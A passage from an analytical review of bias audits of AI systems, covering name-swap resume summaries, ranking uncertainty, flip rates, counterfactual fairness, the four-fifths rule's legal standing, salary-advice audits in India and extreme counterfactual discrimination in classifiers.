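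Measuring the highest ratios on separate data also corrects their size. The pair at the top of a list of 28 probably got there partly by luck, so its ratio tends to be too high. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 14 AI model benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?*. They chose the best model using half of the tasks and scored it again on the other half. They averaged the difference between the winner's two scores over 200 splits, and the mean across benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points. A bias audit can avoid the problem by using half of the resumes to find the pairs with the highest ratios and the other half to report those ratios.

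### Intervals for ranks

A ranking reported without a margin of error looks more precise than it is. The auditor can get intervals for the ranks from the same bootstrap of career histories that gives intervals for the ratios, by ranking the 28 ratios in every repetition.

Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved that the standard bootstrap can fail when items are tied or nearly tied. Suppose two pairs have the same true ratio, but one happens to be 0.03 higher in the sample. Every resample starts from that chance gap and adds new noise to it, so the pair that was higher in the sample will usually rank higher in the resamples too. More data don't solve this, because the chance gap and the noise shrink at the same rate.

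Their remedy is to draw fewer histories than the data contain. The noise in each resample is then large compared with an accidental gap, while large real gaps still stand out. The number to draw is hard to choose because small resamples can also hide modest real differences. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues set it to the sample size raised to the power of 0.9, which would mean drawing about 534 of the 1,073 histories.

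The method was applied to the results of 173 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks. Two systems tied for first place with a score of 79.2%. They came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed system came first in 26.4%. The 80% intervals for both leaders' ranks ran from first to sixth, and the method put 13 systems in the top tier.

Researchers disagree about how to resample related items. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues resample whole tasks, so that all systems are compared on the same selection. Hall and Miller found that the equivalent procedure can mislead in studies of genes, and they sometimes recommend resampling each item separately. For the 28 pairs, resampling whole histories seems safer, because separate resampling would ignore the fact that two pairs that both include Asian male names share half of their summaries.

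Another approach starts from the differences between ratios. In *csranks*, a guide to the software package of the same name, Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) compare an item with every other one, using confidence intervals wide enough to cover all the comparisons together. If three of 28 items are significantly higher than the item and ten are significantly lower, the method places it between fourth and 18th. The errors don't have to be independent, but the method needs an estimate of how strongly they are correlated.

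We can roughly estimate how uncertain Gemma's ranking is. Agency ratios near 1.9 have a standard error of about 0.035, so if the ratios were independent, two of them would have to be about 0.15 apart to differ significantly after correction for 27 comparisons. Gemma's highest ratio is 1.934 and its tenth is 1.818, a difference of less than 0.12, so the interval for the top pair's rank would extend at least to tenth place. The list may well contain the right pairs, but their order means little.

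The same intervals show which pairs belong in the top ten. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026), which is about ranking language models, classifies each item as certainly in the top *k*, certainly outside it, or unresolved. For GPT-4o-mini's agency scores, most or all of the 28 pairs would probably be unresolved. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) describes a test of whether two samples have the same top *k*, which an auditor could apply to the two halves of the resumes.

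If the data don't support a full ranking, a few broad grades may be enough. Kline and colleagues graded 97 large US employers by how much less often they contacted applicants with distinctively Black names. The estimates for individual companies were noisy, even with up to 1,000 applications sent to each. Their method weighs the benefit of ordering two companies correctly against the harm of reversing them. For a single comparison, they required a probability of at least 80% before ranking one company below another. When they applied the method to all the companies at once, with information about each one's industry, they got only four grades. They expected about 5% of all pairs of companies to be in the wrong order, and the grades had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the true order. A complete ranking would have been more informative on average but contained many more mistakes.

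### Stable rankings and surnames

A ranking can also be stable for reasons unrelated to race or gender. Four of the 28 pairs share both a race and a surname, which might by itself keep their ratios low. If these four always came last and the other 24 were in random order, the expected correlation between two rankings would be 0.37, and the top tens would share 4.2 pairs on average. The four pairs therefore can't explain correlations above 0.8.

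The surname combinations alone could produce this much agreement between cutoffs. With one surname for each race, there are six combinations of different surnames, each with four pairs of groups, plus four same-surname pairs. Suppose these seven sets of four kept the same order at every cutoff, while the order within each set was random. The expected correlation between two rankings would then be 1 − 35/1,827 = 0.98, where 35 and 1,827 are the sums of squared deviations of the ranks within the sets and overall. The top tens would share nine pairs on average. For Llama's agency results, the correlations are 0.97 to 0.99, and the top tens share 9, 8 and 9 pairs.

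Llama's list also has this structure. Its first eight agency pairs are the four that combine Asian with white names and the four that combine Asian with Hispanic names. A random order would put two complete surname combinations in the first eight places about once in 200,000 tries. Every Asian applicant in the audit has the surname Yang, so the pattern could equally mean that Llama responds strongly to Asian names as a group or that its summaries change when "Yang" replaces "Schwartz" or "Vazquez".

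Changing the cutoff can't distinguish between these explanations, because the surnames are the same at every cutoff. An audit with several surnames for each race could distinguish between them by testing whether the same pairs still rank highest.

The choice of score matters too. Guey and colleagues compared how eight of their tests ranked nine models and found agreement of W = 0.07, below the average of 0.12 expected from random rankings. They then added six older or smaller models to make differences easier to detect. The reliability of one test rose from 0.39 to 0.71, but the six tests available for the larger group still agreed no better than chance. They conclude that the tests probably measure different things, although they had too few models to rule out weak agreement. Similarly, a ranking of group pairs by agency could be perfectly stable and still differ from a ranking by another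 quality of the summaries that matters more to a recruiter.

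## Do extreme differences in wording change hiring decisions?

A gap in agency scores matters to an applicant only if the wording behind it changes an employer's decision. Nghiem and colleagues tested whether it does in their hiring simulation. Gemma and GPT-4o-mini acted as hiring managers and rated each applicant from 1 to 10 for competence, agency (here, the potential to take initiative and lead) and overall fit with the job.

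The judges received the original resume, the evaluative fourth sentence of a summary, or the full summary. Each condition covered 5,000 matched sets of eight names, or 40,000 texts. The main results use Gemma's summaries, whose evaluative sentences had varied most with the applicant's name. Only the resumes showed the name, so the name itself could affect a judge's decision only in the resume condition.

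### Ranges and flip rates

The range is the highest of the eight fit ratings minus the lowest. The flip rate turns ratings into decisions. Suppose an employer interviews everyone rated 6 or higher, and *k* of the eight versions of a resume reach that score. The eight versions form 28 pairs, and in *k*(8 − *k*) of them one version passes and the other fails, so the flip rate for the set is

k(8 − k) / 28

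If the ratings are 7, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5, six versions pass and two fail. The flip rate is 12/28, or 43%, and the range is 2. The flip rate is zero if all eight versions get the same decision, and it reaches its maximum of 16/28, or 57%, when four pass and four fail. The average flip rate over all sets is the probability that two randomly chosen names on the same resume would lead to different decisions.

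| Text judged | Judge | Flip rate | Mean range | Sets with a gap of 2 or more | Sets with any difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | GPT-4o-mini | 5.6% | 0.53 | 5.4% | 47.4% |
| | Gemma | 2.9% | 0.35 | 8.1% | 27.2% |
| Evaluative sentence | GPT-4o-mini | 8.8% | 0.74 | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| | Gemma | 10.2% | 0.71 | 20.6% | 43.6% |
| Full summary | GPT-4o-mini | 4.4% | 0.47 | 5.9% | 40.2% |
| | Gemma | 4.4% | 0.42 | 8.3% | 32.2% |

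Ratings varied most when the judges saw only the evaluative sentence. The range roughly doubled for the Gemma judge but grew by only 40% for GPT-4o-mini, and large gaps became about 2.5 times as common with both. With full summaries, the Gemma judge's ratings varied by an intermediate amount, but GPT-4o-mini's mostly varied less than with resumes. These results only partly match what Nghiem and colleagues say, which is that the range roughly doubles, the share of large gaps triples, and full summaries fall in between.

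Most of the gaps were small. For the evaluative sentence, gaps of three points or more occurred in at most about 3% of GPT-4o-mini's sets and 7% of Gemma's. Because ratings are whole numbers, the mean range equals the share of sets with a gap of at least 1, plus the share with a gap of at least 2, and so on. The first two shares add up to 0.71 for GPT-4o-mini, whose mean range is 0.74, and 0.64 for Gemma, whose mean range is 0.71. This leaves at most about 0.03 and 0.07 for the share with a gap of at least 3.

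The flip rates also give a range for how many applicants could be affected. A set with mixed decisions has a flip rate between 25% and 57%, so an average of 8.8% means that between 15% and 35% of sets had at least one version that passed and one that failed. For the Gemma judge's average of 10.2%, the range is 18% to 41%.

Flip rates depend on where the cutoff falls as well as on how much ratings vary. GPT-4o-mini's average fit rating was about 5.6 for the resumes, 6.3 for the evaluative sentences and 7.0 for the full summaries. With a cutoff of 6, a full summary is more likely to pass under every name, so its low flip rate may partly reflect higher ratings rather than more consistent ones. Nghiem and colleagues checked other cutoffs and found higher flip rates for the evaluative sentence throughout the range from about 4 to 8.

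An employer would probably see a full summary or a resume, not one sentence from a summary, so the relevant flip rates are 4.4% for full summaries and 2.9% to 5.6% for resumes.

### Sets with the largest agency gaps

To connect the ratings with the earlier scores, Nghiem and colleagues picked out the sets whose evaluative sentences had the widest range of agency scores, roughly the top 10%. These are GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the sets based on Gemma's summaries:

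| Text judged | Mean range, widest agency gaps | Mean range, other sets | Gap of 2 or more, widest agency gaps | Gap of 2 or more, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | 0.53 | 0.54 | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| Evaluative sentence | 1.30 | 0.69 | 33.9% | 12.1% |
| Full summary | 0.85 | 0.43 | 15.2% | 5.1% |

Sets with extreme differences in wording were about three times as likely as other sets to have a large gap in fit, whether the judge saw one sentence or the full summary. But there were only 446 of these sets, compared with 4,440 others. By these percentages, when the judge saw only the evaluative sentence, about 151 of the sets with extreme agency differences had a large gap, as did about 537 of the others. Only about 22% of the large gaps were therefore in sets with extreme agency differences, so it is misleading to say that the tail of agency scores drives the instability.

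Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the evaluative sentence acts as an anchor, partly overriding the facts in the first three sentences. The comparison can't show this, because the first three sentences also differ between versions, and may differ more when the last sentence does. A direct test would keep the first three sentences the same and swap in the evaluative sentences from the other seven versions.

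A regression on pairs of names gives a similar picture. It predicts the absolute gap in fit from the absolute gaps in agency and subjectivity:

| | GPT-4o-mini judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|
| Added gap in fit per 1.0 of agency gap | 1.41 | 2.42 |
| Added gap in fit per 1.0 of subjectivity gap | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Predicted gap in fit when both are zero | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Share of variance explained | 9% | 17% |

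An extreme agency gap of 0.5 is associated with an extra 0.7 points of disagreement for one judge and 1.2 for the other. Even the pair of groups with the highest tail ratio has an average agency gap of less than 0.05, which corresponds to only about 0.07 or 0.12 extra points. Most of the variation in fit has other sources. The regression also can't establish that agentic wording influenced the judges, because sentences with different agency scores usually differ in other ways too, including which skills they mention.

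### The missing reruns

The range over eight names includes the effect of names, the ordinary variation in the summaries and any variation in the judge's own ratings. The simulation has no matching range over eight reruns of one name, so we can't tell how much of the range comes from names.

Even a slightly inconsistent judge will often give differing ratings in a set of eight. Suppose a judge rates an applicant 6 nine times out of ten and 7 the other time, whatever the name. Two ratings would differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), but a set of eight would contain a difference 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸ − 0.1⁸). When GPT-4o-mini judged the evaluative sentences, the ratings happened to differ in the same share of sets.

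The resume condition can't serve as this baseline. A resume is identical in all eight versions except for the name, while a summary can change each time a model writes it, so ratings would vary more for summaries than for resumes even if names had no effect on either.

The results for GPT-4o-mini's own summaries suggest that this matters a great deal. Changing the name barely affected those summaries beyond what a rerun did. The overlap in words between evaluative sentences, for example, was only 0.004 lower across names than across reruns. Yet with the same judge, fit ratings varied about as much as they did for Gemma's summaries:

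| Model that wrote the summaries | Mean agency tail ratio | Mean range, evaluative sentence | Gap of 2 or more | Mean range, full summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.68 | 0.74 | 14.0% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.03 | 0.80 | 13.7% | 0.58 |

Eight reruns under one name would probably have produced nearly the same range for GPT-4o-mini's summaries. The range for Gemma's would probably have been smaller, because its wording changes less often when the name stays the same. How much smaller is unknown, so the share of the 8.8% and 10.2% flip rates due to names is also unknown.

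This also undermines the suggestion by Nghiem and colleagues that flip rates of 5% to 10% may be conservative lower bounds on real-world bias. They compare these rates with the 50% difference in callbacks that Bertrand and Mullainathan found. But that is a difference between two groups' callback rates, while a flip rate includes disagreements in both directions, some of them due to chance.

Measuring the missing baseline for flip rates would take little extra work. The expected flip rate is the probability that two versions get different decisions, so unlike the range, it doesn't rise with the number of versions. Two runs per name are therefore enough. Nghiem and colleagues already have two summaries for every prompt, so they could have the judges rate both and count how often the decisions differ under the same name. For resumes, they would only need to repeat the ratings.

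Removing the name from the resume would make all eight versions identical, so any differences in the judge's decisions would come from its own inconsistency. It would also be a practical remedy, because if the employer deleted the name before a model wrote the summary, the name could not affect the wording, though the wording could still vary between runs.

### Does the directional disparity disappear?

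When the judges received resumes, their ratings differed consistently between groups. Under the GPT-4o-mini judge, white male names had the lowest average fit, 5.50, and Black and Hispanic female names had the highest, 5.66. Nghiem and colleagues report the largest gap as 0.17 points before rounding. The racial gap is in the opposite direction from the one in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment.

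That gap is small compared with the differences between resumes. Demographic group explains at most 0.14% of the variance in any rating by either judge. But ratings are whole numbers, so an average gap of 0.17 could mean that one name earned an extra point on about one resume in six. If many of those resumes were close to the cutoff, selection rates could differ noticeably.

Nghiem and colleagues conclude that judging only the evaluative sentence eliminates this directional disparity. They used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the ratings and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher. According to their text, no test of the evaluative sentence was significant under the GPT-4o-mini judge, and every p-value was above 0.50. Their table disagrees:

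| Summaries by | Judge | Competence | Agency | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | GPT-4o-mini | 15.59* | 17.72* | 8.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 17.20* | 15.66* | 16.51* |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 4.35 | 6.07 | 4.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Gemma | 3.14 | 2.64 | 1.88 |

The numbers are test statistics, and an asterisk marks p below 0.05. Two of the three results for Gemma's summaries are significant under the GPT-4o-mini judge, and the third has a p-value of about 0.3. The statement in the text is accurate only for GPT-4o-mini's summaries.

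The test is also a poor choice for matched sets because it treats the eight versions of a resume as eight unrelated applicants. Good resumes get high ratings under every name, so the group averages are much more alike than they would be for separate applicants. If the groups were independent and names had no effect, the statistic would average 7, but the twelve published values for full summaries average 1.1, and none is above 1.84. A test this insensitive could miss a real but modest disparity. The Friedman test, which ranks the versions within each set, would be more suitable.

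The directional disparity shrank by about three-quarters, but the published averages suggest that a small disparity remains. For Gemma's evaluative sentences, GPT-4o-mini's mean fit ratings range from 6.28 for both groups of Asian names to 6.32 for white and Black female names. The regression implies that ratings of two versions differ by about 0.3 points on average. If the 5,000 sets were independent, chance would then produce a spread of about 0.02 among the eight group means, half the observed 0.04.

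Two other checks found no directional pattern in the sets with extreme agency gaps. No group was the highest or lowest scorer significantly more often than the others, and differences between groups were no larger in these sets than elsewhere. With about 450 sets for each model's summaries, these checks could detect only fairly large imbalances.

The judges saw names on the resumes but not in the summaries. Hiding the names may account for the whole reduction in disparity, so the reduction can't be attributed to summarization itself.

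### Is symmetric instability unfair?

Nghiem and colleagues argue that large differences are harmful even when they favor each group equally often. One of their reasons is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) define in *Counterfactual Fairness* as making the same decision about a person whatever group they belong to. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the summaries violate this standard because changing only the name changed the rating.

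That is true if the two outputs have to be identical. But *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) compares distributions instead. An applicant who passes 90% of the time under either name meets that standard, even though two single decisions, one under each name, would disagree 18% of the time.

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a related measure, the Unfairness Score, which is the share of people whose predicted label would change if their demographic information did. The score is easy to interpret when a program always gives the same answer, but a language model's answers can vary between runs. As with the flip rate, an auditor who runs each version once would therefore get a score above zero even if names had no effect.

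A name swap also tests only one kind of counterfactual. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone applying the definition must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge how close they are to the actual one. A person of another race might have attended a different school or held different jobs, but the resume audit changes only the name.

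*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* also argues that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects this because parity compares groups, while counterfactual fairness concerns what would happen to the same individual if their group were different. Silva gives examples of predictors that satisfy parity but violate counterfactual fairness. In hiring, half of the resumes might pass only under A names and the other half only under B names. Both groups would have a selection rate of 50%, but every applicant's result would depend on the name.

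The other reason is arbitrariness. Nghiem and colleagues cite Creel and Hellman's *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021) for the view that arbitrary exclusion can be harmful whichever group it affects. But Creel and Hellman argue more narrowly that arbitrariness is a moral concern only in special circumstances, such as when many decision-makers using the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, arbitrarily exclude the same person again and again.

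Whether the resume summaries meet that condition depends on whether the differences repeat. Suppose ten employers use the same model, and each qualified applicant has a 10% chance of rejection. If the decisions are independent, almost nobody is rejected by all ten, but if the model always responds the same way to a given name and resume, one applicant in ten is. Nghiem and colleagues paired each resume with three job postings, so they could check whether a name that lowers an applicant's rating for one posting also lowers it for the other two.

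When a model's outputs are equally unstable for every group, the main objection to calling this discrimination is that it is a reliability problem, to be fixed by making the model more consistent. An applicant who loses an interview because the model happened to produce a different phrase has been treated badly, but not because of race or gender, since the same thing could have happened under any name.

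This objection is convincing for differences that also occur between reruns with the same name, but not for differences beyond those. Repeated runs can separate the two. If a resume passes 90% of the time under either name, single decisions under the two names disagree 18% of the time, but majority decisions from nine runs per name disagree only about 0.2% of the time. If a resume passes 90% of the time under one name and 10% under the other, single decisions disagree 82% of the time, and majority decisions disagree more than 99% of the time. Using the majority reduces noise and makes a real effect of the name easier to detect, even if that effect favors different groups on different resumes.

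The tail ratios suggest that Gemma's summaries contain some differences of the second kind, although batching or sensitivity to any change of surname could also explain the ratios. The hiring simulation doesn't show how many of these differences affect the final decision.

### What a selection-rate test can miss

The four-fifths rule, with its threshold of 80%, compares only selection rates. Here are two invented models, each of which judges 1,000 resumes under an A name and a B name:

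| | Flips in both directions | All flips against B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass under both names | 500 | 500 |
| Pass only under the A name | 50 | 100 |
| Pass only under the B name | 50 | 0 |
| Fail under both names | 400 | 400 |
| Flip rate | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate, A names | 55% | 60% |
| Selection rate, B names | 55% | 50% |
| B rate divided by A rate | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The first model changes its decision on 100 resumes but has identical selection rates. The rule can't detect this pattern, however many decisions flip, as long as equal numbers flip in each direction.

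The second model also passes, even though every changed decision goes against B names. If all flips go in one direction, the ratio of selection rates is 1 − *f*/*s*, where *f* is the flip rate and *s* is the higher selection rate. The ratio falls below 0.8 only if *f* is more than a fifth of *s*. At the Gemma judge's flip rate of 10.2%, the rule would flag a completely one-sided disparity only if the higher selection rate were below 51%. A paired test would easily detect the second model's bias, because chance would almost never produce 100 flips in one direction and none in the other.

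An employer can't find balanced flips in its hiring records either, because each applicant appears there under only one name. It would need a name-swap audit to find them, and also reruns to attribute them to names.

### The legal standing of the four-fifths rule

According to the law firm NT Lakis, the rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It measures differences between groups but does not define illegal discrimination. The National Law Review explains that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than others, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent.

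The Guidelines are now close to losing their federal backing. In a June 9, 2026 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The department said the Guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations, effective July 31.

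The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, has proposed rescinding the Guidelines. The change would not affect how other agencies interpret them. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule as of early December 2026.

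Former agency leaders dispute the legal argument. In a response summarized by Husch Blackwell, they say that the Supreme Court has long treated the two parts of Title VII as compatible. They also criticize the opinion for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

Withdrawing the Guidelines would leave the statute in place, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that employers could still be liable for disparate impact. Experts interviewed in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep analyzing their selection rates.

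Symmetric instability doesn't fit easily under either disparate impact or disparate treatment. A disparate-impact claim would normally need a difference in selection rates, which symmetric instability doesn't produce. If an applicant's name consistently changes the model's output, that looks more like disparate treatment, but disparate treatment requires intent, and an employer may not know that names affect the output.

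## What do other audits find when they look beyond the average?

Audits that look for unusually large differences define them in different ways. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models for advice on pay and prices in India and counted how often the answers for two groups were more than 10% apart. Monjezi and colleagues fitted distributions to the largest changes in the predictions of conventional classifiers, which predict a yes-or-no outcome from data such as age and occupation. Eloundou and colleagues estimated how often a user's name leads ChatGPT to give a harmfully stereotyped answer. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person's religion, gender or race changes the priority that models give an emergency call.

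| Audit | What counts as extreme | Baseline | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues | Two amounts more than 10% apart | None | Measured separately, by ranking the groups |
| Monjezi and colleagues | The 50 largest changes for each group | The 50 largest changes for the other group | Included |
| Eloundou and colleagues | A pair of answers that fits a harmful stereotype | Pairs that reverse the stereotype | Included |
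| Guey and colleagues | An average shift of at least half a priority level | Variation across different opening and closing phrases | Included |

### Salary advice in India

In each prompt, an imaginary software worker or computer science graduate mentioned one identity, such as belonging to the Brahmin caste or coming from a village, and asked what salary, raise or counter-offer to seek, or what price a freelancer should charge. Nair and colleagues used 87 identities in six categories: caste, religion, region, gender, disability, and urban or rural home. They combined these with 81 job and service profiles and two or three wordings of each question, in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each model received 39,150 prompts at temperature 0.

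The relative pair gap is the difference between two answers divided by their average:

Δ% = |Sₐ − S_b| / ((Sₐ + S_b) / 2) × 100

If a model suggests 1,000,000 rupees for one group and 1,200,000 for another, the gap is 200,000 / 1,100,000, or 18.2%. The violation rate is the share of pairs with a gap above 10%. Nair and colleagues chose that cutoff in advance and don't present it as a universal threshold for fairness.

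Across all nine models and both languages, the mean gap was 20.2%. These are the English results, together with two measures of how consistently the models ranked the groups:

| Model | Mean gap | Pairs above 10% | Agreement across prompts (Kendall's W) | Agreement across question wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3% | 25.2% | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.7% | 27.1% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
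| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 32.0% | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.3% | 19.3% | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| GLM 5.1 | 16.5% | 43.2% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 52.3% | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.7% | 49.0% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.0% | 64.3% | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Sarvam 105B | 39.8% | 77.5% | 0.12 | −0.08 |

The mean gap and the violation rate rank the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.88 in English and 0.90 in Hinglish. The main exception is Claude Haiku 4.5, which has the lowest violation rate but only the fourth-lowest mean gap in English. Of Haiku's pairs, 80.7% differ by 10% or less, so they contribute at most 8.1 points to its 14.3-point mean, and the remaining pairs must differ by at least 32% on average. Gemini has a mean gap of 8.3 points, and 25.2% of its pairs differ by more than 10%. Those pairs can average at most 33%, and only if all its other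 pairs match exactly. Haiku therefore has fewer large gaps than Gemini, but they are almost certainly bigger on average.

The published margins of error for these figures are too narrow because the researchers resampled pairs as if they were independent. The 191,700 English pairs for each model come from 19,575 prompts, which use only 225 combinations of profile and question. Gemini's 25.2% has a published interval of 25.0% to 25.4%, which implies a standard error of 0.1 points. In the worst case, if either all or none of the pairs from each combination exceeded 10%, the standard error would be 2.9 points. The difference between Haiku and Gemini could then be due to chance, although Haiku also has the lower rate in Hinglish.

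The overall figures also mostly reflect region and caste. Nair and colleagues compared identities only within a category, and of the 852 possible pairs, 711 come from the 30 regional identities and 24 castes, while ten come from gender.

The 10% cutoff is easier to exceed when the answers are small numbers. If a model suggests raises in whole percentage points, a one-point difference exceeds the cutoff between 9% and 10% (a 10.5% gap) but not between 10% and 11% (a 9.5% gap). This may be one reason questions about raises often produced the largest gaps.

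### Which groups get the higher figures?

The size of a gap doesn't show which identities got the higher amounts, so the researchers measured direction separately. For every combination of profile and question, they ranked the identities in a category by the amount the model suggested, then used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agreed. With 18 to 81 rankings in each test, unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.01 to 0.06. The highest English averages, about 0.27, are well above that, but they correspond to an average correlation of only about 0.25 between pairs of rankings. The agreement was statistically significant for 98 of the 108 combinations of model, category and language.

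The rankings depended heavily on how the prompt worded the question, such as whether it asked what salary to "expect" or to "target". For each model and category, Nair and colleagues took the lowest correlation between the rankings from different wordings, then averaged it over the types of advice. Only one of 108 results, Gemini's ranking of genders in Hinglish (0.88), reached their 0.85 threshold for strong agreement. The test is demanding because it uses the lowest of up to three correlations. Unrelated rankings would average about −0.1, close to Sarvam's results of −0.08 in English and −0.03 in Hinglish.

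Some comparisons did have a consistent direction. Several models suggested higher figures for people with no disability than for people with an intellectual disability. In pricing questions, models often recommended charging customers from the largest cities more than customers from villages. Gaps in counter-offers were larger but less consistent in direction.

DeepSeek and Sarvam have some of the largest gaps and the least consistent rankings. Nair and colleagues conclude that these models' disparities are larger but less predictable in direction. Ordinary variation would produce the same pattern, as it did for GPT-4o-mini in the resume audit, and neither the mean gap nor the violation rate corrects for that variation.

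### The largest changes in conventional classifiers

Monjezi and colleagues didn't have this problem, because a conventional classifier normally gives the same prediction whenever it receives the same data. They trained four types of classifier on ten tasks, such as predicting income, credit risk or heart disease, which gave 40 combinations. For each person in the test data, they changed the recorded race, sex or age group and calculated

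d = f(x, other group) − f(x, own group)

where *f* is the predicted probability of the favorable outcome and *x* is everything else in the person's record. A positive *d* means that the person would do better as a member of the other group. The method uses only the largest values of *d*, so it measures the worst disadvantage in each group:

1. Take the *k* largest changes, for every *k* from 10 to 50, and divide their standard deviation by their mean. This is the coefficient of variation, and it has to be below 1 + 1/(4*k*).
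2. If the test fails, generate artificial people who resemble the group's real members, add them to the data and repeat the test, for up to 20 minutes.
3. Set the cutoff so that 50 changes exceed it.
4. Fit a generalized extreme value distribution to them. Like the generalized Pareto distribution, it has a scale and a shape, but it also has a location parameter, which gives a typical value for the extreme changes.
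5. Subtract the location for the privileged group from the location for the unprivileged group. The researchers call the result extreme counterfactual discrimination.

In a neural network that predicted income, changing a person's recorded race lowered the probability of a high-income prediction by 0.04 on average for white people and raised it by 0.03 for Black people, a gap of 0.07. The location parameters for the extreme changes were 0.15 for white people and 0.28 for Black people, a gap of 0.13. The top 50 changes were a smaller share of the white sample because it was larger, so using the same share of each group would have widened the gap.

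The check in the first step may be too lenient. For an exponential tail, the coefficient of variation is 1 if it is calculated from the amounts by which the changes exceed the cutoff. The printed algorithm calculates it from the changes themselves, which gives a much lower number. A power-law tail with an exponent of 3 would fail the check with a coefficient of 1.73 if the algorithm used the excesses, but it passes with 0.58 because the algorithm uses the full changes.

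Monjezi and colleagues counted a difference above 0.05 as discrimination. By the extreme measure, 19 of the 40 combinations showed discrimination, compared with 10 by the average measure. The two measures were within 0.02 of each other on nine of the ten tasks for logistic regression, but on only two for neural networks. Changing the group in a standard logistic regression shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, so all the probabilities move in the same direction and by a limited amount. A neural network can combine race or sex with other information, so changing race or sex may have a large effect on a few people and little effect on the rest.

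### Large changes in both groups

Comparing the extremes of two groups can still hide large changes. For a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, the locations on the income task were 0.54 for white people and 0.55 for Black people. In the most extreme cases, changing the recorded race raised the predicted probability by more than 0.5, whether the change was from white to Black or from Black to white. Extreme counterfactual discrimination was only 0.01 because the two groups were affected almost equally. A trained random forest always gives the same prediction for the same input, so chance variation between runs can't explain this symmetric instability.

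The same thing happened when the researchers tried to make the income-predicting neural network fairer with exponentiated gradient, a method that trains a model under a limit on differences between groups. The average odds difference, which averages the gaps between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates, fell from 0.05 to 0.02. But the largest change expected among 2,000 people rose from 0.16 to 0.95 for white people and from 0.47 to 0.81 for Black people. Extreme counterfactual discrimination still shrank from 0.13 to 0.08 in absolute terms, because the extremes in the two groups had moved closer together.

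Monjezi and colleagues tested four such methods on all 40 combinations. The methods kept or improved the average odds difference in 63% of cases but worsened extreme counterfactual discrimination in 35%:

| Method | Average odds difference, mean | Cases improved | Extreme discrimination, mean | Cases improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.03 | 19 of 40 | 0.20 | 15 of 40 |
| STEALTH | 0.07 | 14 of 40 | 0.04 | 31 of 40 |
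| MAAT | 0.07 | 6 of 40 | 0.08 | 12 of 40 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.08 | 4 of 40 | 0.12 | 9 of 40 |

Exponentiated gradient had the best average odds difference but the worst mean for extreme discrimination. When the researchers tuned neural networks and logistic regressions to reduce extreme discrimination directly, it fell in 18 of 20 cases, and the average odds difference improved in 9.

A similar trade-off could occur in language models. Nair and colleagues repeated their salary questions with an added instruction to be fair and unbiased. The instruction cut Sarvam's mean gap in English from 46.8% to 34.9% but increased GLM 5.1's mean gap in both languages. They judged the instruction by the mean gap, which doesn't show whether the largest gaps also shrank.

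### Extrapolating beyond the data

A fitted tail can also estimate changes rarer than any in the sample. The return level for *m* people is the size of change expected about once among them. For the original neural network, these were the estimates:

| Number of people | Return level, white people | Return level, Black people |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.47 |

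None of these figures required real extrapolation, because the test included 25,658 white people and 3,076 Black people, enough for the researchers to have read rough values from the sorted changes. For instance, 50 of the white people, or one in 513, had changes above 0.12, which is also the return level for 500 people.

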